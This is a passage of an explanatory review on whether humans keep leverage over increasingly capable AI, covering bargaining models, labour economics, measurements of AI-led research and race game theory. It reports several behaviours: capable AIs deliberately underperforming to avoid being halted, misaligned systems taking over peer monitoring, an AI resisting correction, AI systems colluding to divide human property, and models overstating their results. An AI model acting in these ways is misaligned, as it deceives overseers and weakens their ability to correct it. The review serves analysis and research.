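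More alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In one example, where capability jumps from 2 to 100, they happen in 65% of the possible futures when the AI has no alignment and in 86% when alignment is 0.8. This is because a fairly aligned AI gives people such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose in the second. Halts disappear only once alignment passes about 0.995. Mohseni concludes that people should build any commitment device while they can still refuse to go on, since its terms must also be bargained over.

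The result explains only when people would want to stop AI, because the model assumes that humanity is a single party that can stop it at will. In reality, companies and governments also have to worry about each other.

People also need to know when to halt, and a rule of halting any AI that looks too capable could make that harder. Suppose that people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it, that such systems are fairly rare, and that an AI loses less by hiding its ability than it expects to gain by continuing to operate. Mohseni shows that every highly capable AI would then hide its ability, including the aligned ones, because they also lose by being halted. People therefore couldn't infer from a low test score that a system is weak, or from deliberate underperformance that it is misaligned. The proof assumes that AI systems understand the rule and value continuing to operate.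 Developers could weaken the incentive to hide by basing the decision to halt on more than capability, or by getting better at detecting deliberate underperformance.

### Selection among AI systems

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time, so a good bargain with one system might not last. Suppose that aligned systems leave people 20% of the resources they control, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems spread in proportion to what they keep. Misaligned systems then spread faster, because they keep 100% while aligned ones keep 80%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, misaligned systems still keep 85% on average and spread faster than aligned ones.

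Monitoring AI systems with other systems from the same population creates a tipping point. If monitors catch 80% of misaligned systems when nearly all the monitors are aligned, and each caught system loses half its resources, the expected penalty is 40%, twice what is needed to offset the misaligned systems' advantage. But the catch rate falls as misaligned systems take up more of the monitoring jobs. Once they make up half the population, the penalty no longer outweighs their advantage, and they take over.

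Several AI systems that all care about people can create a different problem, also seen in charitable giving, where each would rather the others provided the support. Mohseni proves that if even one system with resources is insufficiently aligned, people's share eventually falls to x_h or below.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about spreading. Today AI systems mostly don't own anything, and companies choose which ones to copy, largely by what customers will pay for. Mohseni accepts that this is more like animal breeding than natural selection. The result fits a future in which AI systems control resources and use them to spread.

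*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a similar process among people. People who keep the ability to manage without AI are at a slight disadvantage in normal times and benefit only when AI fails. Many generations of AI pass within one human generation, so small risks add up. If each of 30 AI generations had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 3%. When failures are rare enough, selection may leave too few independent people to restrain AI. Reliable AI could therefore weaken human control without anyone intending it. The model measures success by number of offspring, and selection of that kind is far too slow for a change that might take a decade. But a company that pays for backup staff it rarely uses faces the same pressure from cheaper rivals.

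### Who keeps the leverage

Treating humanity as one party also hides competition among people. If several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni proves that this holds however much the AI depends on them. Suppliers keep leverage only if nobody can replace them or if they control the supply together, as members of a strong union do.

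In a computed example, 5% of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5. Average human wellbeing could therefore look fine while most people were worse off than before AI. But the gap comes from two assumptions, that the majority bargains less effectively and that it would lose more in a conflict. When Mohseni gave everyone the elite's values for both at an independence of 0.5, the majority needed no alignment either. The bargaining assumption is not arbitrary, though, because controlling a bottleneck is a good reason to expect an advantage.

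### What happens to wages

The best support for the claim that AI will need people less comes from models of full automation. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. AI eventually takes on all work essential to growth, such as producing energy. People may keep some other work, such as hospitality and live performance. For either kind of work, nobody pays a person more than it would cost to replace them with computing. Computing is never free, so wages stay above zero, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

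In this economy, total output is what computers produce plus what people produce. If everyone went on strike, output would fall by the amount of their wages. As labour's share of output approaches zero, people have almost nothing to withhold, even if they are well paid. Restrepo derives the rise in independence that Mohseni assumes, but only by assuming that AI can do all work and that computing becomes abundant.

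Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to. The proof holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, because otherwise workers in the zone would have to compete with AI for land and energy. It also compares the final outcome with an economy that has no computing, so wages could still fall far below their level just before full automation.

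Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how steep such a fall could be. They rank tasks by how much computing each takes, and let machines take over harder tasks over time. In one illustration, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, total wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Wages end at the level they would have if machines did nothing, which is consistent with Restrepo's result.

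In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if enough work remains too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can do everything, however much people save. In a simulation where AI quickly takes over many jobs but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and later recover as investment catches up. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even though machines could do them. Reserving the work of judges would protect some human influence as well as income, as long as people kept enough influence to keep those jobs reserved.

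### The argument from comparative advantage

Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an hour of medical appointments is worth $1,000 if an AI does it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same computing power could earn $2,000 on electrical engineering, it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave medicine to the doctor. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that each party does the work for which it gives up the least in other opportunities. Smith says computing power will always be limited, so AI will always have more valuable work to do than the jobs left to people.

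Restrepo accepts that people still add value but not that their pay must keep up. When a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country usually makes some of everything, and its costs set the prices. Similarly, an AI economy with abundant computing would do some of the work people do, and the cost of that computing would cap their wages. Smith expects the value of AI's alternative uses to rise without limit, whereas in Restrepo's basic model the value of each unit of computing settles at a constant. Growth in knowledge could narrow this disagreement, since Korinek and Suh find that automating innovation also raises wages.

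Smith allows for an exception, because people and AI both need energy. If more energy could always be turned into more AI, AI's owners might bid up the price until people could not afford food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but most disappeared once the land and effort they took up became more valuable for other uses. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he described it as an argument for some kind of limit on data centres. He thinks governments would step in before people starved, which is plausible while governments still answer to those people.

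Mohseni replies that comparative advantage only shows that people add something, so θ is below 1. People can stay above the baseline by trade alone only if what they add is worth more than the share they need and nobody else is willing to supply it for less.

### Whether AI would simply leave people alone

Matthew Barnett disputes the idea that people would be in danger once they are useless. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and the discussion below it, he argues that as people become less important, AI can harm them more easily but has less reason to. Most people today, for example, never think about hunter-gatherers, let alone see them as a threat. Barnett expects that people could at least have a "comfortable retirement", because AI would create so much wealth. He adds that AI systems might adopt norms against harming the weak because they expect newer systems to overtake them.

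Mohseni agrees in part. If AI can achieve its goals without taking anything people have, δ is 0 and people keep their baseline even with no leverage. An AI whose goal needs only limited resources would also have little reason to take more. But farmers and settlers took most of hunter-gatherers' land without needing to hate them, so that example is not reassuring.

Even an AI with modest, satiable goals might resist correction, and people may value both their income and the power to correct it. If people put half the weight on that power and the AI is close to achieving its goal, the alignment it needs to accept correction is about 0.17 when corrections succeed 10% of the time and 0.64 when they succeed 90% of the time. Better oversight sets back the AI's goal more, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it. But the required alignment does not grow with the AI's capability, which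 makes satiable goals well worth having. A comfortable retirement for humanity would still be a loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

### Whether law could take the place of leverage

In a 2009 post that appears in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among much smarter robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly wants neighbours who are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". Hanson hopes the robots would keep peace among themselves using the same law that protects people's property, so that people could live on what they own.

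*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes starting with the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI that can earn and keep money through honest trade has more to lose from a fight with humans, and both sides could benefit from many small deals over time. The case is strongest while AI still wants human goods and services. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

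Mohseni's general objection is that somebody has to enforce the law. If people no longer have the power to do so, an AI must, and whether the law protects people then depends on that AI's alignment. This seems an incomplete answer to Hanson. If seizing human property made AI systems doubt that their own property was safe, the resulting losses would grow with the AI economy, so this deterrent need not weaken as human threats do.

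Hanson's hope has a weakness, which is that AI systems might agree on rules that protect one another and leave people out. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Barnett's essay, argues that capable and selfish AI systems could do this and divide people's property among themselves. Human societies have often protected some people's property while seizing that of others. Settlers, for example, respected each other's deeds to land they had taken from its inhabitants. A shared law is therefore more likely to last if people write it while AI still depends on them, and if AI systems cannot easily separate human claims from their own.

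## Measurements of how much people still steer AI and depend on it

Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less, but nobody has directly measured how much AI could do if people stopped helping. Researchers have measured how much work people hand over to AI, which is easier, and in AI research that amount is growing fast. People can hand over work and keep their influence over it, just as a manager still controls a delegated job if the manager can judge the result and take the job back. They lose influence when they can no longer do this, perhaps because nobody remembers how to do the work, or because stopping would cause greater losses than they are willing to accept.

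### How much AI research AI does

AI companies are a good place to measure how much people still steer AI, because their staff use the newest systems and because automating AI research would remove one of the main reasons those companies need people. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. These figures call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and models tend to rate AI output favorably. But this bias could explain the rise only if it also grew over those six months.

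Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A single company could truthfully report both this number and the other company's seemingly contrary one, because they count different things. A project that an AI leads under supervision can consist entirely of code changes that a person steered at some point.

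Neither number measures whether research is going faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic between August and October, using internal data and staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers, and AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

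Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the result as confirming what the companies' own staff had warned about. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter, but Anthropic presumably handed over the easy parts first.

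Code output is a poor guide to research output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what this meant for their research. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found under every model he tried that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Kwa also says that Claude checked his mathematics and no second person did, so the study itself depended on AI in a small way.

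Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. The figure is about eight times in a rival model, and Anthropic's own estimate implied closer to 40. These differences matter for how much leverage researchers have. A walkout by half of them might slow progress only a little if progress depends mostly on computing power, but nobody can say with confidence whether it does.

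### What the tests of ability found

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Testers give AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rate each task by how long it takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that it doubled about every 3.6 months.

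*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's calculation to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

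An AI with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, so the figure doesn't mean that AI can replace someone for three working days. Somebody has to find the failures. This is easy if a computer can check the answers, and the AI can then try again, but otherwise a person has to read the work. Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

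*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports similar gaps. Models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

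This comparison is harsh on AI because Owen and Bye picked a paper whose authors had succeeded, and most human researchers who spent the same money looking for a new method would probably fail too. The result is good evidence that AI could not reliably produce a successful new idea on demand in October 2026, but weaker evidence that it was far worse than an ordinary researcher.

Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65% in October. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The models reused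 existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that makes Anthropic's self-rated 26% hard to interpret.

### Why these results can all be true

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has a hunch about why training runs become unstable and describes it to an AI agent, which writes the code, runs forty experiments overnight and drafts a summary. The researcher notices that the summary misses the interesting result and asks for ten more runs. Some measures would count this project as led by AI, although a person steered it. The agent did work that would take a person days, so it has a long time horizon, and it sped up the company's research. But the researcher, not the agent, thought of the question and recognised the answer, and those are the two abilities Epoch tested in AI.

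The pattern also fits how companies train AI. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the measures on which progress sped up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. There is no similarly quick way to check research judgment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division of labour among the company's customers. In about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

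Research judgment may not remain a human task for long. Anthropic compared the next steps Claude chose at difficult moments in real research sessions with those a human researcher chose. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even if Claude never gains good research judgment, people could end up doing only the small share of the work that sets its direction, according to an extract from an Anthropic essay on the link blog skybrian-links. If that share were 5%, one person could steer twenty times as much work as before. Each remaining researcher would have more influence over the research, but the company would need far fewer of them, and those who lost their jobs could no longer influence it by withholding their work.

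### Whether researchers could take the work back

Human engineers could probably still do this work without AI for now, since they did it two years ago and most of them are still around, but many may be reluctant to. METR found such reluctance when it tried to measure how much AI speeds people up. One trial needed software developers to do some of their tasks without AI, for comparison. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the trial became unreliable because developers declined to take part or held back work. They still knew how to program, but many would no longer choose to do it without AI.

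METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was too small and because people answer such questions inaccurately. The pilot covers only one task, though, and because everyone had AI, it cannot show what either group would have managed without it.

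Delegation to AI could become permanent if people lose the skills to do the work themselves. Anthropic's coding study found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction, so expertise still gives people more control over AI. But people have mostly built that expertise by doing the work they now delegate. Anthropic's study of its own staff raises the question of how they will keep their technical skills. No one has published a test of how well teams perform without AI after relying on it for several years. Such a test would reveal far more about lost influence than the share of code an AI writes.

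### What AI does to the people who use it

People outside the laboratories also delegate a lot to AI. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere found that people handed over tasks with real consequences in more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Businesses delegate even more, automating nearly eight in ten of their interactions with Claude in an earlier study covered in eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. A company that has built a model into its billing system can still remove the model, but has to rebuild the system to do so.

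In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied whether AI affects people's control over their own beliefs and choices. (Two of the four authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could lead users to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or hand over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. They call this disempowerment potential because they could rarely tell from a single conversation what the person did next.

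One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the grades were within one level of human grades. This is a lenient test, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those that humans graded severe.

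Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Rates this low are sensitive to small grading errors. If the grader wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, since the filter discarded about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean about 76,000 severe cases of false belief daily.

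The potential for harm is concentrated in conversations where values matter. It was moderate or severe in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which makes up about 40% of use. In some conversations, people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me". They noticed the problem and could write the next message themselves. But people who adopted a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement mostly went on believing it, and it is hard for people to take back their own judgment when they don't know they have given it up.

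User complaints are unlikely to correct this. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more often than to the average conversation, though they rated these conversations poorly if they had acted on them and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program used in training AI that predicts which answers people will like. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the responses the model scored highest neither reduced such answers nor increased them much.

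Conversations with the potential to disempower users seem to have become more common. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase was gradual. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. They may have become more willing to confide in AI, or the more vulnerable ones may have started leaving more ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

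The study bears only indirectly on whether people can change how AI develops, since someone can hold accurate beliefs and make every choice independently while having no say over AI companies. The definition also leaves out most loss of skill. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered. The study suggests that effects on individuals could spread to society because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' work reflects the users' values less faithfully, a growing share of what society produces will too.

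### Wages, jobs and government

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of income should be falling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share, which covers only the output of businesses outside farming, looks less stable than the 60% of US GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite. It was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the main cause. A further drop would also be hard to attribute to AI, because the share moves with profits, prices and the business cycle.

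*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records from ADP, a large US payroll company. It found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both results could be right, since firms can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. However, they describe the labour market before the agents of 2026, which do far more of a job than a chatbot could.

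"Exposed" can also mean several things. A job may count as exposed because people often bring its tasks to AI, whether or not the AI does them well. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure that accounts for how often Claude succeeds and how important each task is to the job. Anthropic reports that Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects by this measure, but that its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

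Having fewer beginners may reduce human influence more than one would expect from the wage figures. Today's senior engineers and lawyers can check AI's work because they learned by doing the same work themselves, badly at first. If firms stop training juniors, no job losses will appear in the unemployment figures, but in fifteen years there may be too few experts to take the work back.

Data on government are the scarcest. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. In a trial at the end of 2024, 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as drafting and summarising, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials who draft rules with AI can still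 change every line. It matters whether they do, but nobody publishes how often they reject or substantially rewrite what the AI gives them.

### The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues want

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. For most of them there is a rough substitute at best.

| Proposed indicator | Closest existing measure | What nobody yet collects |
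|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Labour's share of income | AI's earnings as a category separate from labour and capital |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Anthropic's 26% of its own research | Figures for decisions, and for companies in other industries |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | None | Any regular figure |
| AI's influence on its users | Sharma and colleagues' rates for Claude | Comparable rates for other chatbots, and for the same people over time |
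| AI's role in law, policy and security | Scattered reports and trials | The share of rules and official decisions that AI drafts or makes |
| AI's part in lobbying | None | Any regular figure |

AI's share of GDP would be useful but could mislead in either direction. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If an AI does a lawyer's work for a few dollars, that work adds almost nothing to GDP, so AI's share could stay small even after it had taken over most legal work. Labour's share could also stay high while people lost influence, if companies kept paying people to approve decisions they no longer understood.

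Kulveit and colleagues say it is still an open question how to tell when AI is helping people and when it is displacing them, and where the tipping points lie. Records of how often people overrule AI, and what happens when they do, would come closer to answering these questions than counts of how much work AI does, which cannot answer either. Anthropic's September proposal includes a measure of how well people can oversee and intervene in what its agents do, and a plan to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. Someone would still have to decide in advance what level should cause alarm, because if a company's AI does a little more each month, no month will look very different from the one before.

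## Game theory of racing and holding back

In Mohseni's model, humanity can halt AI as a single party, but in practice several companies and at least two governments would each have to stop. Each has to guess what the others will do, so they may all race even if they all fear the outcome.

People often explain racing with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Two such countries would like to slow down together. But each would rather win than let the other win, and each thinks its own AI would be safer, so both race. To stop racing, they need something from outside the game, such as an enforced treaty.

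The stag hunt is a more hopeful game. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each should go for the stag if he expects help and for the hare otherwise. Cooperation lasts once both expect it, because neither gains by abandoning a partner who has turned up, but mutual distrust lasts just as well, because neither can catch the stag alone.

### When holding back is the best reply

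Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argued in a March 2026 essay that the race to superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and neither side dominates the world if humanity survives.

The best choice then depends on how much the country values the worlds it might survive into, and Carlsmith gives no figures for that. Count extinction as 0, a world the country leads as 1, and the shared world as v. Against a rival who holds back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × v. Holding back is the better reply only if

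0.9v > 0.5, which means v > 0.56.

Suppose the shared world is worth 0.6 and a world the rival leads is worth 0.2. If both race, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Country races | 0.50 | 0.29 |

This is a stag hunt, because the country does best by copying its rival. If the shared world were worth only 0.5, a country whose rival held back would get 0.45 by also holding back and 0.5 by racing. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, since both countries would race and get 0.29 each when they could have had 0.45 each by holding back.

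Whether the shared world is worth more than 0.56 depends largely on how much each side fears the other's victory. If the shared world's value is halfway between those of winning and losing, it exceeds 0.56 when a country values a world led by its rival at more than a ninth of a world it leads itself. Many governments might admit in private that they value it that much.

Even in a stag hunt, holding back takes a lot of trust. With the payoffs in the table, the country should hold back only if it is at least 84% sure that its rival will too, because it loses 0.21 by holding back against a rival that races, and only 0.04 by racing against one that holds back. If the shared world is worth 0.8, about 49% is enough. The stag hunt is therefore more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but only moderately so unless both sides value the shared world highly.

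Carlsmith points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling here. US officials who insist that China would never stop, for example, may make either country less likely to stop. This is also a reason to take the AI employees' statement of July 2026 seriously, even though it bound nobody. Such a statement can change what each side expects of the other, which can affect the outcome of a stag hunt but not of a prisoner's dilemma.

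Racing can be a mistake even against a rival who races. Suppose that either country's project could kill everyone, that the two fail independently, and that a country's own project has a 50% chance of going well and its rival's has a 40% chance. If both race, the chance that both projects go well is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the risk of extinction is 80%. Suppose also that the country values a world in which it wins at 1, a world in which its rival wins at 0.5, and extinction at 0. If it races and each side is equally likely to win, its expected value is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. If it stands aside, only the rival's project can cause extinction, and its expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

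But all of this depends on the players believing in the danger. A government that thinks the risk is 2% no matter what anyone does has little reason to hold back, and if it expects to win, it may not even want a treaty that slows everyone down. Carlsmith accepts that this can make the real situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about the risk would probably do more to persuade such a government to hold back than assurances about what its rivals intend.

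### The number of racers and what they know

Developers also choose how much care to take while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

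A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

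s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a larger μ makes it safer, because skipping precautions gains less when skill decides most races.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous too, which is the paper's most surprising result. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

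| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team with a comfortable lead can be careful and still stay in front, but with enmity at 1, a team that leads by only 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster to do so. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the risks. Adding teams can then lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

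AI companies today look more like the teams that know everyone's skill. They publish their test scores, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts any developer's lead at a few months. Secrecy is a doubtful remedy, though, because it can undermine the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues note. Reducing enmity seems more promising. In the model, when five teams know nobody's skill, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

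The exact percentages mean little, because the model leaves out much of what might slow a real race. Teams can't wait, drop out, or sign agreements, and careless developers never lose customers or face penalties from regulators. Merging teams would usually lower the risk in the model, but it would also leave fewer people in charge of the technology. Carlsmith's main worry about slowing AI internationally is that it could concentrate power in this way.

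### Threats of sabotage

Rivals can also try to make racing less rewarding. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that countries could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, and carrying out the threat if necessary.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country facing a restrained rival got 0.5 by racing and 0.45 by holding back. Suppose that successful sabotage puts both countries back where they were, but the racing country also loses 0.05 through wrecked data centres and wasted effort. It then ends up with 0.40, so racing is worse than holding back if sabotage works more than half the time.

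This kind of deterrence needs no treaty and very little goodwill. Carlsmith thinks its potential to grow out of existing rivalries is a serious advantage, but that it looks dangerously unstable. It stops working once a country can defend its projects well enough, which gives every country a reason to defend or hide its projects. An attack could also start a war between great powers. A government that dreads such a war may still prefer it to waiting if it thinks a rival's AI is about to end its independence.

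Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose a way to make such attacks less tempting. They consider a case where the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else, and rivals fear that it will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure that this is possible, partly because the US would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, but rivals' fear of it could be enough to start a war. They suggest that the US commit to not threatening other countries' survival, even if its AI would let it. The US could still build that AI at full speed, so this kind of restraint is different from Carlsmith's.

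Such a promise is hard to believe, for much the same reason that Mohseni's increasingly powerful AI cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. A penalty that looks huge now may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and a different president may be in office by then. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and the adversary may no longer be able to. Removing the ability to do harm would be more convincing, for instance with hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, though some versions of this approach depend on technology that does not exist yet.

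Patell and Guest reply that the promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring decisive power, a 50% chance that the US would then get it, and a 50% chance that the US would use it to destroy other states. The rival then sees a 12.5% risk of being destroyed. A promise that halves the third chance lowers that risk to about 6%, which may be too low to justify a war. And the promise only has to last until the rival catches up.

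Some Americans may see this as a gift to their adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that the US would do it to avoid a very destructive war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability when it could have arranged them to win. It makes sense to ask the government for promises even though companies build the AI, because rivals may not see much difference between the two. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

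The proposal would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which would make mutual restraint easier to reach. It does not address the danger that no one, not even the country that made the promise, controls the AI.

### Bostrom's case against a long wait

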